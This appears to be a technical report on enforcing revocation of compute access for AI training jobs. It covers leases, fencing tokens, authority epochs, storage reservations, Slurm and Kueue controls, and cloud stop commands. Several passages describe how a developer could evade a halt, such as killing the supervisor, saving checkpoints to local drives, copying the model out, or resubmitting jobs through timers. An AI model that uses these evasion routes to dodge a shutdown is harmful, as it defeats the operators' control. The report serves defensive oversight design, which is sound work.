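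An expired token stops a job that the scheduler has already accepted only if the job still needs the token. A job that regularly fetches data from a protected service would fail at its next request, but a job that already has its data would keep running.

The standard for revoking a token before it expires is RFC 7009, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013). It requires issuers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, because of how services check them. Some access tokens are references that a service must look up with the issuer each time, so the issuer can cancel them immediately. Others are self-contained, and a service can verify them without contacting the issuer. Cancelling these early requires an additional connection between the issuer and the service, which the standard does not define. Lodderstedt and colleagues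 suggest using short-lived tokens instead.

The standard is also meant to let a program cancel its own tokens, for example when a user logs out, not to revoke someone's access against their will. The issuer rejects a request to cancel another program's token. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a way for an outside party, such as a security tool, to request the revocation of all of a user's tokens. Neither the standard nor the draft would end a job that the user had already submitted.

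Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, an attacker who already has an access token can use it for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, the company tried shorter token lifetimes, but they made services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

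Microsoft instead lets services subscribe to important events, such as an administrator disabling an account, so that they can reject the user's token before it expires. Microsoft calls this continuous access evaluation and aims for a near-immediate response, though an event can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. The tokens last up to 28 hours, and Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* presents the longer lifetime as protection against outages.

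This combines the outage protection of a daily lease with a much shorter delay, provided the revocation event arrives. If access were revoked at noon on Wednesday, a service would normally reject the token by 12:15. If the event never arrived, a token issued just before noon could remain valid until 4 pm on Thursday. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer token lifetimes "aren't necessarily good".

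Continuous access evaluation checks access only when a program makes a request. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, the documentation for a product that collects account data from Entra ID, notes that a long operation fails if an administrator disables its account partway through. But a training job that makes no further requests would continue. Microsoft acknowledges a similar problem when several people edit a document at once, since a user may keep access until they close the document.

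The feature is also limited for the accounts that automated jobs use. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests to Microsoft's Graph service and excludes managed identities, which are accounts whose credentials Microsoft's cloud handles automatically.

*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a common format for such events. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved it as a final standard in September 2025. One of its eight event types is for revoked sessions, but none is for jobs, so a cluster operator would have to write a program that cancels a user's jobs when it receives a revocation event.

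### A lease for every process

In October 2026, Metere described a system that applies leases to running jobs. Each process has a supervisor that sends a signed message, or heartbeat, at regular intervals. A small hardware device attached to the machine holds the signing key, and the heartbeat reports whether the device has detected tampering. The process gets a lease only if enough coordinator programs agree, which means three when there are four coordinators.

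Each heartbeat has a higher number than the last and can earn only one lease. When an attacker in one test resent 623 old heartbeats, none of them renewed anything. The supervisor calculates when its lease ends as follows:

expiry = time the heartbeat was sent + length of the lease − margin

The supervisor times the lease with a clock that counts elapsed time, so changing the computer's date has no effect. If the lease expires, the supervisor pauses the process until a new one arrives. It kills the process on eviction or if the device reports tampering. A program can also request permission from its supervisor before an irreversible step, such as writing a checkpoint. When the coordinators change the membership or the rules, they raise an epoch number, which counts changes in authority, and every process needs a new lease.

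Metere tested the system on one computer with a 16-core processor, which ran the four coordinators and all 16 processes of a molecular simulation. Heartbeats were one second apart. In the overhead test, with ten-second leases, the main computation took 12.49 seconds without supervision and 12.45 seconds with it. With the simulation running on a GPU, the times were 5.07 and 5.05 seconds. These are averages of three runs, and the differences are within normal variation. The extra three seconds or so at the start and end of each job would be negligible in a training run lasting weeks.

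Other tests measured how quickly processes stopped:

| Event | Lease | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four coordinators killed during a simulation | 6 seconds | All 16 processes paused after 3.2 seconds and resumed 1.3 seconds after the coordinators restarted |
| Two of four coordinators killed while 16 AI agents ran simulations | 10 seconds | All 16 agents paused after 7.8 to 7.9 seconds and resumed 2.0 to 2.1 seconds after the restart |
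| One process's device removed (imitated by deleting a file) | 6 seconds | Process killed after 0.05 seconds |
| Shared hardware device detached | Not stated | First process killed after 0.3 seconds |

Both pauses came before the full lease term had passed, as the bound predicts. The paused simulation later finished normally, so a brief outage only delayed it. Killing a single process ended the whole simulation, because the others could not continue without it. Metere warns that some software for parallel jobs may treat a paused process as failed. Jobs that use such software would have to be killed when a lease expires and later restarted from a checkpoint.

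In these tests, failures and attacks triggered the stops. The tests did not measure how long a healthy job takes to stop after an operator withdraws permission, though the lease would expire in the same way if the coordinators stopped renewing it.

Scaling up is a bigger uncertainty. If 10,000 processes each sent a heartbeat every second, they would generate about 300 times the traffic of ten-minute leases renewed every five minutes. Metere designed the coordinators for a few hundred small transactions. In one attempted test, about 28 processes needed new leases at once, but their shared device could sign only about 20 messages a second, and eight processes paused for roughly a second. A cluster would have a device on every server, but Metere has not yet tested the system on more than one machine.

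Metere works for Enclawed, which sells the hardware device and the system's monitoring software. The core software is open source, and Metere has published the scripts for the overhead and stopping tests, so others can repeat the tests.

By default, the supervisor runs under the same user account as the job. This makes it easy to install without an administrator's help, but it also lets the job's owner shut the supervisor down and leave the process running. The coordinators would see that the lease had expired but could not stop the process. To enforce leases on an unwilling developer, the cluster's operator would have to run the supervisors under a separate account that the developer cannot control.

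## Fencing tokens and epoch checks

A supervisor can enforce a lease only while it is running, even if the developer cannot tamper with it. Suppose a server's lease runs until 12:10, but the server freezes at 12:04 while saving its part of a checkpoint. If the server resumes at 12:40, it may go ahead with the write it was about to make. The supervisor froze too, so it may not check the lease until after the server has sent the write.

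Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes this failure in programs that share a file. A program takes a lease on the file to keep other programs from changing it at the same time, then pauses for longer than the lease lasts. Some programming languages pause a program to clear unused memory, usually briefly but sometimes for minutes. A program can also pause while it waits for a disk, or because someone suspended it by accident. When it resumes, it writes to the file as if it still held the lease. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

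Checking the lease just before the write does not solve the problem, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. The network can also delay a request from a program that never paused. In one incident at GitHub, packets took about 90 seconds to arrive. With that delay, a write sent at 12:09:30 under a valid lease would arrive at 12:11, a minute after the lease expired. Hazelcast's lock service documentation, *FencedLock*, adds that a request can arrive late even after the program that sent it has crashed.

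### Numbering the holders

The remedy is to have the resource itself accept or reject each request. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains how Google did this with Chubby, a service that grants locks to programs. A program typically holds a lock for hours or days, for example while acting as the master of a group of servers. Each time a lock goes from free to held, Chubby raises a counter. The new holder attaches the counter's value to its requests to a file server, which rejects any request with a value lower than the current one. According to Burrows, an existing system needs only two new statements and one extra parameter to use this scheme.

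Kleppmann calls this number a fencing token. The storage service keeps a record of h, the highest token it has received. When a request arrives with token t, the service applies this rule:

- If t is lower than h, refuse the request.
- Otherwise, accept the request and set h to t.

Kleppmann's example runs as follows:

1. Client 1 acquires the lease with token 33 and then pauses.
2. The lease expires, and client 2 acquires it with token 34.
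3. Client 2 writes to the file. The storage service accepts the write and records 34.
4. Client 1 resumes and sends its write with token 33. The storage service refuses it, because 33 is lower than 34.

The rule does not use a clock, so it works no matter how long client 1 was paused. The etcd project, which develops an open-source store that programs can use for locking, publishes a small demonstration in which the user revokes client 1's lease by hand and runs client 2, which writes successfully. When the user resumes client 1, its write fails with an error.

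Fencing tokens are useful when a training job restarts. If a server loses its connection and the scheduler restarts the job on other machines, that server may later reconnect and overwrite part of a newer checkpoint. If each attempt gets a higher token than the last, the storage system can refuse writes from the old attempt.

The counter must never repeat a value or go backwards. Kleppmann points out that a counter on a single machine is lost if the machine fails, while counters on several machines get out of sync. Generating the tokens therefore probably requires a consensus algorithm, which lets several machines agree on one value. Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, a locking method that identifies holders by random values, so it cannot tell which of two holders is newer. Redlock's author published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by the conclusion.

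For servers that cannot check tokens, Chubby has a cruder safeguard called a lock-delay. If a lock's holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby keeps the lock unavailable for up to a minute so that late requests can arrive before anyone else takes over. Burrows describes this as imperfect, and a 90-second delay like GitHub's would outlast it.

### Checking and writing in one operation

Chubby's locks are advisory, so holding a lock on a file does not prevent other programs from changing it. Burrows explains that the locks often protect resources belonging to other services, and enforcing them would have required extensive changes to those services. Unless the storage system checks the tokens, a lock works only if every program respects it.

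The storage system also has to make the check and the write one indivisible operation. Suppose it checks a request with token 33 against its record, which is also 33. Before it carries out the write, a request with token 34 arrives and goes through. The write with token 33 then overwrites the newer data, because it has already passed the check. This is the time-of-check problem again, inside the storage system. A database can prevent it by putting the check and the write in one transaction, so that the old holder's write either finishes before the recorded token changes or does not happen.

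A full checkpoint is too large for one such operation. The trillion-parameter model's checkpoint is 14 terabytes and could take a few minutes to save. If the token changes partway through, the storage system will hold an incomplete checkpoint. One solution is to save the data first and then write a small file that marks the checkpoint as complete. Burrows mentions using a final write this way for complex changes. An atomic check on the final file prevents software from loading an incomplete checkpoint by mistake. But someone could still try to recover the model from the unmarked data, so if the model is dangerous, the storage system should check every write.

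### Revocation without a new holder

The highest-token rule protects a new holder's data from the old holder, but only once the new holder sends a request and the storage system records its higher token. If the issuer revokes client 1's lease and gives it to nobody else, the highest recorded token remains 33 and client 1 can keep writing. Client 1 can also keep writing if the issuer has granted token 34 to client 2 but client 2 has not yet used it.

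This does little harm when the aim is to keep files consistent, because client 1's late write arrives before client 2 has written anything. But when an issuer revokes permission to train a model, there may never be a client 2. Chubby raises its counter only when a free lock gets a holder, and Hazelcast raises its token only when a lock gets a new owner, so taking a lock away raises neither. In the etcd demonstration, the user revokes the lease explicitly, but client 2 writes before client 1 tries again. Under the highest-token rule, client 1's write would succeed if the user never ran client 2.

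The issuer itself therefore has to send the new number to the storage system. The storage system keeps a minimum, m, instead of recording the highest token it has received, and refuses any request with a token below m. When the issuer raises m from 33 to 34, client 1 loses access even though nobody holds token 34. The storage system should confirm the change, because if the message is lost, m stays at 33. Once it has done so, no write with token 33 can succeed, provided that the check and the write are a single atomic operation.

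If the storage system already uses the highest-token rule, the issuer can get the same result by acquiring the lock itself. It receives token 34 and sends one harmless request to the storage system. It also has to withdraw the developer's permission to acquire the lock, or client 1 could obtain token 35.

Alternatively, the storage system can consult the lock service. Burrows says that a server can compare a token either with the latest one it has observed or with its cached copy of Chubby's records. The cached copy is better for revocation because the server can learn of a change from it without hearing from a new holder. Chubby keeps these copies up to date with leases, much as Gray and Cheriton proposed for shared files, and normally extends each lease by 12 seconds. If an issuer kept the current number in a Chubby file, an unreachable storage server could delay a revocation only until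 its lease ran out. During a Chubby outage, however, the storage server would have no reliable number and would have to either refuse all writes or accept some without a check.

Burrows and Kleppmann were mainly concerned with delays and faults, not with people trying to evade the rules. If client 1 could choose its own token, it could send 35, which would also lock out the rightful holder of token 34. To enforce a revocation against an unwilling developer, the issuer has to put the token in a signed permission that the storage system can verify.

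With a fence at the storage system, the developer can save nothing more after time d, the time needed to deliver the decision. The system checks every write, so there is no wait for the next check. The fence only blocks writes. It therefore needs no grace period or time to stop processes, but it also does not stop the computation.

### Authority epochs

A fencing token identifies successive holders of a lock, while an authority epoch counts changes in what someone is allowed to do, so it can rise without a new holder. Cloud platforms can apply a similar rule based on time by refusing credentials issued before a cut-off.

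Mehdi Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* applies epochs to AI agents. In its main example, a trading agent gets authorisation for an order under epoch 41, and the order enters a queue. Before a worker program submits the order, the system reduces the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, and the epoch rises to 42. The worker compares the two numbers and refuses the order. If the rules allow another attempt, the order must go through full authorisation again.

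The developer's second training job is in the same position. Suppose the scheduler accepted it on Monday under epoch 41, and Wednesday's revocation raised the epoch to 42. If the scheduler compared the two numbers at launch, it would refuse to start the job.

In Shajari's design, the epoch rises only if a change in circumstances or policy alters what the agent may do. The system then refuses any request whose epoch differs from the current one, even if the agent's permissions have increased, so raising a trading limit also invalidates queued orders. The epoch never returns to an earlier value. In one test, unusual market conditions reduced the maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and raised the epoch from 1 to 2. When conditions returned to normal, the system restored the $10,000 limit under epoch 3, so an order from epoch 1 would remain invalid.

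A single epoch covers all of an agent's permissions, which could be disruptive on a cluster. If a developer's storage quota counted as part of its permissions, changing the quota would invalidate the authorisation for every job. Shajari suggests separate counters for different tasks or resources but has not built them.

Sometimes only one request loses its approval. In another of Shajari's examples, an agent is allowed to place orders of up to $10,000, but a particular $8,000 order loses its compliance clearance. The epoch stays the same because the agent's general permissions have not changed. Shajari proposes a second version number to invalidate the order, though the prototype does not include it. An issuer would need something similar to stop one of the developer's two jobs without stopping the other.

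To test the epoch check, Shajari authorised an action under epoch 1, raised the epoch to 2 and then tried to carry it out. The gateway refused the action, and the simulated broker received no calls. In a control test, Shajari changed a dashboard's colour theme, which had no bearing on the agent's permissions. The epoch stayed the same and the action went ahead.

The test sent the outdated action straight to the gateway, so it did not cover an order waiting in a queue. It also did not cover a revocation that arrives after the gateway's check but before the broker accepts the order. Shajari says the broker must help close this gap, for example by comparing the epoch and accepting the order in one transaction.

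The comparison took 0.08 microseconds on average. This is a lower bound, because both numbers were already in the same program. On a cluster, fetching the current epoch over a network would probably take much longer than comparing it.

### Cutting off the machine or its storage

A cluster's operator can also fence a machine without help from the software running on it. Red Hat's *Fencing* describes how Pacemaker, a program that manages groups of servers, does this. Power fencing turns the server off, for example through a remotely controlled power switch. Fabric fencing leaves the server on but cuts its access to the network or a shared disk.

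Pacemaker uses fencing mainly to deal with servers that have stopped responding. Red Hat's *Configure Fencing* warns that such a server may still be accessing data, so starting its work elsewhere could corrupt the data. The fencing device must not depend on the server it cuts off, so Red Hat rules out logging in to a server and telling it to shut down, except in tests. Revocation must not depend on such a command either if the developer controls the server and could ignore it.

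Fencing a large cluster may take a while because a Pacemaker fencing device carries out one action at a time by default. If one device served all 1,250 servers in the noon example and took five seconds for each, it would need an hour and 44 minutes. Separate devices for each server, which are common in Pacemaker clusters, could work in parallel. When an administrator starts fencing by hand, Pacemaker's default time limit is two minutes. If the first attempt uses all the available time, Pacemaker does not try again. Red Hat also reproduces a warning that one fencing program may report success before the server is off.

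Power fencing stops the computation and erases the model from the accelerators' memory. With no grace period, the job loses all progress since its 11:30 checkpoint. Pacemaker can also fence a server by rebooting it, but a rebooted server could rejoin the cluster and start the developer's second job. The operator should therefore leave the servers off, or at least remove them from the scheduler's list of available machines.

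Fabric fencing at the storage system often relies on reservations, which let a drive restrict access to particular machines. SUSE calls this resource-level fencing. The Linux kernel's *Block layer support for Persistent Reservations* lists several ways to end a reservation:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Release | Ends the reservation and the restrictions that came with it |
| Preempt | Replaces the holder's reservation with a new one |
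| Preempt and abort | Replaces the reservation and cancels the old holder's outstanding commands |
| Clear | Removes the reservation and every machine's registration |

An ordinary preempt command removes the holder but does not cancel writes the holder has already sent, so some of the checkpoint could still reach the drive after the developer loses access. The preempt and abort command is meant to prevent this. NVMe, a standard for connecting fast drives, makes the same distinction, according to the NVMe Manual's *NVME-RESV-ACQUIRE(1)*.

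A system may accept the abort command without fully implementing it. In a February 2024 discussion of a patch (Liu and Grimberg, 2024, *nvmet: support reservation feature*), Grimberg asked how Linux's software for sharing NVMe drives could carry out preempt and abort. Liu agreed that the software did no useful work to abort commands. Later versions may differ, but an operator who relies on the command should test it.

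The operator should preempt the developer's reservation and hold the new one itself. Using "clear" would be a mistake here, because without a reservation the drive no longer restricts access. The new reservation has to be "exclusive access", which blocks other machines from reading as well as writing. A "write exclusive" reservation still lets any machine read the drive, so the developer could copy the 11:30 checkpoint.

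A fence also has to survive a restart, because the developer could regain access if a drive lost its reservation in a power cut. Reservations on Linux are therefore expected to survive a loss of power, and they must also cover every connection between a machine and the drive.

Ceph, an open-source storage system, lets an administrator evict a machine without naming a successor. Ceph puts the machine on a blocklist, which cuts it off from the storage servers, and any data it has not yet sent is lost. The blocklist is part of a numbered map of the system. Before other machines can use the same files, they must have a version of the map that includes the eviction. Older Ceph documentation warns that blocklisting a machine in the central copy of the map is not enough, because the update must also reach every server that handles later reads and writes.

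An evicted machine can reconnect by mounting the file system again, and the blocklist entry in the older documentation's example expires after an hour. To make the revocation permanent, the administrator also has to cancel the developer's credentials. Ceph also lets administrators turn off blocklisting for evictions. An evicted machine then loses its session with the server that manages file names and permissions but can still exchange data with the storage servers.

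### Where to put the fence in a training job

Suppose the revocation at noon raises the epoch from 41 to 42, and the new number reaches the cluster at 12:10. The effect depends on where the cluster checks it:

| Place of the check | Running job | 12:30 checkpoint | Second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job launch | Continues | Saved | Refused |
| Each training step | Stalls within about 20 seconds | Not reached | Stalls at its first step |
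| Checkpoint storage | Continues | Refused | Can run but cannot save |

**Job launch.** A check at launch adds almost no overhead, since the scheduler makes it only when a job starts. It stops queued jobs, and it can stop a running job at its next restart if the cluster treats the restart as a new launch. ByteDance's 28 runs in ten days meant one start every eight or nine hours on average. A developer with direct access to the servers can bypass the scheduler. A developer without that access can submit a single job that keeps its machines and runs one training script after another, so the scheduler checks only once.

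In each training step, the accelerators combine their results through collective communication, for example by adding the parameter changes that each one has calculated. This operation finishes only when every participant has contributed, so if each server checks the epoch before contributing, a single refusal is enough to stall a conventional job. In a job divided into replicas, as at Meta, the other replicas could continue, so every replica needs its own check.

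The comparison would take 0.08 microseconds, a negligible part of a 20-second step. If all 1,250 servers asked the issuer for the current epoch at every step, they would send about 63 requests a second, roughly twice as many as with the ten-minute leases for individual accelerators. The load would still be light, but an issuer outage longer than one step would stall all 10,000 accelerators. Shajari allows a check to use a cached epoch for a limited time and then refuse if it cannot confirm the number. This keeps brief outages from stopping the job, but it delays revocation, as a lease does.

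The bigger weakness is that the developer usually controls the training software and can delete the check. The operator can also prevent collective communication by blocking traffic between the servers at the network switches, which doesn't rely on the developer's software. Each server could still train a small model on its own eight accelerators. Continuing to train the trillion-parameter model would be much harder, because its 14 terabytes of training state would take up 1.75 terabytes per accelerator, far more than one chip's memory.

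**Checkpoint storage.** A check at the storage system prevents the job from saving any further progress there. If the job later ends, the work done since 11:30 is lost unless the developer has saved it elsewhere. The check adds only one comparison to each write, but the operator may have to modify the storage software.

Meanwhile, the job can keep running on 10,000 accelerators. Training keeps updating the model in their memory, and the developer can still test or use it. The developer can also avoid the fence by saving to the servers' own drives. Split across 1,250 servers, a full checkpoint takes only 11.2 gigabytes per server, and the smaller copy needed to run the model takes 1.6 gigabytes per server. If the servers have an outside connection, the developer could then copy the model elsewhere.

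Blocking reads as well as writes makes the fence more effective. A job that regularly fetches training data from the fenced storage would stall once it ran out of data, but a job that already had its data on local drives would continue.

An operator that wants to stop both the computation and the saving of results needs more than one fence, and their order affects how much training is saved. If the operator fences the storage system at 12:10 and then ends the job, the latest checkpoint there remains the one from 11:30. If it first gives the job a five-minute grace period, the job can save a new checkpoint with at least 40 more minutes of training. Allowing the grace period first is better if the developer has only run out of budget and may resume later, but the operator should fence the storage system first if the model is dangerous.

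## Stopping queued and running jobs on clusters and clouds

A fence at the storage system leaves the job running on all 10,000 accelerators. To free them, someone has to end the job through the cluster's scheduler or the cloud provider. Schedulers and clouds also let administrators withdraw a user's access, but this usually doesn't stop running jobs.

### Removing a user in Slurm

A Slurm administrator can withdraw access by deleting the association that links a user to an account. According to Slurm's accounting guide, the change reaches the cluster's controller instantly. However, it affects only jobs that have not started. Even on a site that requires associations, the rule is that "no new job is allowed to run" without one, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual page for Slurm's main configuration file. Any other associations also remain in place, so a user who belongs to two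 accounts can still run jobs under the other.

The controller keeps its own copy of the permissions. According to SchedMD, if it loses contact with the accounting database, it uses that copy until the connection is restored. If an administrator deletes an association during a network fault, the cluster could therefore still accept the user's jobs.

In current versions of Slurm, a queued job can't start if its association has been removed. Auble's *If Association is removed on a pending job* describes the change that introduced this behavior. Previously, Slurm used the next association up the account hierarchy, so the developer's second job might have started under a parent account.

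Before removing a developer's permission to run jobs, an administrator usually has to deal with both the queued and the running jobs, because either can block the deletion. Fulcomer (2019) warns in *How to delete an association* that this makes the process hard to automate.

An administrator can change a user's limits while jobs are queued or running. Slurm can cap the number of jobs a user has running and, separately, the total running or waiting. Setting the first cap to zero should keep queued jobs from starting, and setting the second to zero should block new submissions. Neither ends a running job, and neither works unless the site has turned on limit enforcement. Shortening the maximum length of a job also has no effect on running jobs, according to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual page for the accounting tool.

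The exception is a budget of machine time. When an account uses up its budget, Slurm kills the account's running jobs and holds the queued ones, unless the site uses the "safe" setting. An administrator could probably revoke access by cutting the budget below what the account has already used. But this kind of revocation can wear off, because Slurm normally discounts past usage over time. If an account has used U, its new budget is B and the half-life of its usage is h, the account is back within its budget after

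t = h·log₂(U/B)

If recorded usage halves every 30 days and the budget is half the past usage, the queued jobs could start again after 30 days. SchedMD's manual describes a setting that turns off this halving, so that jobs wait until an administrator clears the recorded usage.

According to SchedMD's *scancel*, Slurm cancels a job by waking any paused parts, sending each part a request to terminate (SIGTERM), waiting, and then sending SIGKILL, which a process cannot ignore. The wait is 30 seconds by default, but a site can set it as high as 18 hours. Operators and account coordinators can select jobs by user, account or state, so one command can stop both running and queued jobs.

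### Hold and drain in Kueue

Many companies train models on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs in containers across a group of machines. Kubernetes checks a user's role when the user sends a request, so removing the role prevents the user from creating more jobs but does not stop containers that are already running. If one of these containers fails, the component that manages the job creates a replacement under its own identity, which does not require the user's role.

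Kueue adds a queue to Kubernetes and admits a job when enough quota is free. An administrator can stop a queue with either of two policies, which Kueue defines as follows:

- **Hold.** The queue admits nothing new. Jobs that have reserved quota but are still waiting for admission lose the reservation. Admitted jobs run to completion.
- **HoldAndDrain.** The queue admits nothing new, and Kueue also evicts the jobs it has already admitted.

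If a developer loses access while one training job is running and another is queued, Kueue's Hold setting would keep the second job in the queue but let the first run for the rest of its planned weeks. HoldAndDrain would also end the running job. Kueue's *Troubleshooting delete ClusterQueue* gives a single command that stops every job in a queue and blocks new ones.

Both policies apply to a whole queue, so draining a shared queue would also end other customers' work. An administrator can instead stop a single job. Kueue then puts the job on hold and, if it was running, returns it to the queue as if a more important job had displaced it. The job's record remains, and anyone who can edit it could presumably reactivate the job, so the administrator should delete the record once the job has stopped.

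Kueue's features for using idle machines can also undo part of a revocation. Queues in a group can borrow each other's unused quota. If the developer can submit jobs to another queue in the group, draining the first queue frees quota that a job in the other could use to start. A recent feature lets Kueue create several variants of one job, each for a different type of machine. After one variant starts, variants for better machines stay in the queue, and the job moves if those machines become available. Stopping only the running variant might therefore leave another in the queue.

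Kueue's admission checks are a convenient place to check permission at launch. They let a separate program test a job before it starts and reject it or make it wait. An operator could write a check that compares the job's epoch with the current epoch.

Kubernetes gives an evicted job 30 seconds to shut down by default. The person submitting the job can request a longer period, so an operator that expects resistance needs a rule capping how long that period can be.

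### Roles, credentials and billing in the cloud

On AWS, people and programs usually work through roles, which are sets of permissions that come with temporary credentials. An administrator can revoke a role's active sessions. AWS then refuses every request made with credentials issued before that moment, which is a time-based version of the epoch check.

If an administrator applied the rule at noon, the developer's engineers could no longer start machines with the credentials they had obtained that morning. The 1,250 servers would keep running, because they need no further approval to compute. The rule also doesn't block credentials issued later. An engineer who can still take on the role could get a new set at 12:01, and a server with the role attached gets new ones automatically, so the administrator also has to block new sessions.

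Google Cloud's roles likewise control requests and don't affect machines that are already running. A change to a role normally takes effect within about two minutes but can take seven or more, so an engineer who loses a role at noon might still be able to start a server at 12:05.

Disabling billing has a stronger effect. Disabling it for a Google Cloud project shuts down the project's paid services, including its virtual machines, and may permanently delete some of its resources. This stops a training job, along with everything else in the project. It also works poorly as an automatic spending limit because cost reports lag behind usage, so a job may run over budget for hours before the reports show it.

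Both companies also run training jobs for customers through services that have stop commands. Amazon SageMaker sends the job SIGTERM and gives it 120 seconds to save its results. Google's Vertex AI starts a cancellation but does not guarantee that it will succeed, so the caller has to check the job's state afterwards.

On none of these systems does removing a user's permission, by itself, end a running job:

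| Action | Queued job | Running job | Default grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm: delete the user | Can block the deletion | Blocks the deletion | None |
| Slurm: set job limits to zero | Waits | Continues | None |
| Slurm: cut the budget below past usage | Waits until usage decays | Ends, unless "safe" is on | 30 seconds |
| Slurm: cancel the job | Leaves the queue | Ends | 30 seconds |
| Kubernetes: remove the user's role | Can still start | Continues | None |
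| Kueue: Hold | Waits | Continues | None |
| Kueue: HoldAndDrain | Waits | Returns to the queue | 30 seconds |
| AWS: refuse older credentials | Can usually still start | Continues | None |
| AWS: stop a SageMaker job | Does not start | Ends | 120 seconds |
| Google Cloud: remove the user's role | Can usually still start | Continues | None |
| Google Cloud: disable billing | Does not start | Ends | No guaranteed period |
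| Google Cloud: cancel a Vertex AI job | Usually does not start | Usually ends | No guaranteed period |

### Revocations that wait in a queue

Revocation can be delayed on some clusters. At DHinfra.at, the small Austrian cluster that Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues run, even an urgent revocation has to wait for someone to approve it and then for the program that makes the change to next check the cluster's public website for work. In return, someone who broke into the website would find no cluster credentials there.

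The website periodically checks its records for expired projects, so nobody has to request anything when a project reaches its end date. A project that expires just after a check remains active until the next one. If the website checked every hour and the program polled every minute, an expired project could keep its access for up to 61 minutes, or about half that on average, even if nobody had to approve the change.

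The cluster also serves language models, for which revocation delays are shorter. The system stores the result of a successful key check for 60 seconds, so a revoked key can work for up to a minute. If a project exceeds its budget partway through an answer, the model finishes the answer and the system rejects the next request. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues decided against a faster, cached user directory because it would have delayed membership changes by minutes to hours.

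In this design, all the language models run as Slurm jobs under one shared service account, so a command to cancel a particular user's jobs would not stop a model running for that user. If a user disappears from the identity system, the cluster's software marks the user as missing and stops processing further membership changes, so it would be safer to remove the user's access to the cluster before deleting the identity.

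### An orderly stop

Suppose the noon job runs on Slurm and the revocation reaches the cluster's operator at 12:10. The developer has run out of budget and may return, so the operator wants to keep the training done so far. An orderly stop has eight steps:

1. Block new submissions from the developer.
2. Hold the queued job.
3. Prevent the running job from returning to the queue, and switch off timers that submit new ones.
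4. Signal the running job to save a checkpoint.
5. Wait for the checkpoint to finish.
6. Cancel both jobs.
7. Check the machines and return them to service.
8. Delete the developer's association and credentials.

The operator has to stop new submissions before holding the queue, because Slurm's hold command works from a list of job numbers, and a job that arrives after the list is made would not be held. When Edmon, in *Suspend/Resume/Release/Hold*, asked for a way to hold all of one user's jobs at once, Moe Jette of SchedMD replied that the command had no such filter and suggested listing the user's jobs and turning the list into a script. On Meta's two clusters, users submitted a job every seven seconds on average, so a list can go out of date within seconds.

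The operator could close a partition, a group of machines with its own queue, instead of targeting one user. bwHPC's *Slurm HOWTO for Administrators* describes doing this by setting the partition's state to DOWN. A partition in this state still accepts jobs into its queue, whereas one set to INACTIVE refuses them (Anderson, 2017, *Quick hold on all partitions, all jobs*). With DOWN, the developer could therefore keep adding jobs that would be ready to start when the partition reopened. Either setting would also affect every other user of those machines.

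If the operator cancels the running job before holding the queued one, the queued job starts and the operator has to stop it too. Placing the hold as an administrator also prevents the developer from lifting it, according to *scontrol*, the manual page for Slurm's administration tool.

The third step is needed because of Slurm's restart rules. By default, a batch job can go back into the queue after a machine fails and start again after 120 seconds. If the operator began by switching off servers, Slurm could treat this as a hardware failure and restart the training on other machines. Putting a hold on the running job too prevents this. The hold does not interrupt the job, but keeps it in the queue if it returns there.

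Timers that submit jobs automatically are easy to miss. Slurm can schedule recurring jobs itself, and some sites require an extra option to cancel them, so a general cancellation may not stop them. The operator cannot reach a timer on the developer's own computer. Its submissions will fail while they are blocked, but will start working again if someone lifts the block without checking for the timer.

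Once the queue is secure, the operator can signal the training program to save a checkpoint. This works only if the developer has written the program to respond to the signal. By default, the signal reaches the programs started by the job's script but not the script itself, so a handler in the script would not run. The operator should then wait for the marker file that shows the checkpoint is complete, because cancelling earlier would leave the job only 30 seconds to finish.

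SchedMD warns that sending SIGKILL directly to a Slurm job ends the job's active parts without cancelling the job. The machines remain allocated, and if the job's script is still running and contains a loop that retries failed training, it could start the model again. Pausing a job before cancelling it doesn't prevent it from running again, because Slurm wakes a paused job before terminating it. The job could then run for another 30 seconds, long enough for a training step or an attempt to save.

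Some clusters have fast temporary storage, and Slurm copies its contents elsewhere when a job ends. The copy is useful when an operator stops a job to revoke access, but if the model were dangerous, the operator would want to skip it with the cancel command's "hurry" option.

Jobs on a few machines may not stop when the scheduler tries to end them. In *How to update UnkillableStepTimeout?*, wkudo (2025) reports a job that did not end when Slurm signalled it. Slurm then drained the machine, meaning it stopped giving it new jobs. The usual cause is a process waiting for a disk, which cannot respond even to SIGKILL until the disk responds. wkudo had read that allowing about 120 seconds for a job to end might avoid the problem. If an operator put such a machine back into service too early, the next customer's job could run alongside processes left over from the last one.

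Deleting the developer's association comes last because Slurm would not have allowed it earlier. Until then, the block on submissions has the same effect.

If the first three steps take a minute, the current training step takes up to 20 seconds and saving the checkpoint takes two and a half minutes, the operator can cancel the job by 12:13:50. If the job then takes 30 seconds to terminate and the servers take a minute to clear, the halt is complete by 12:15:20. Without the checkpoint, it would be complete by 12:12:30. The extra 2 minutes and 50 seconds use 472 accelerator-hours and preserve about 6,900 accelerator-hours of training since 11:30. For a dangerous model, the operator would omit the fourth and fifth steps and fence the storage before cancelling the job.

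### When the job restarts itself

Killing one process would eventually make the rest of a conventional job fail, but not immediately. In a job using 10,000 accelerators, the other 9,999 would soon stall, waiting for the missing one's results. By default, Slurm leaves the remaining processes running when one crashes, and the communication software may wait ten minutes or more before it times out. Meanwhile, the model stays in the accelerators' memory and nobody else can use the machines.

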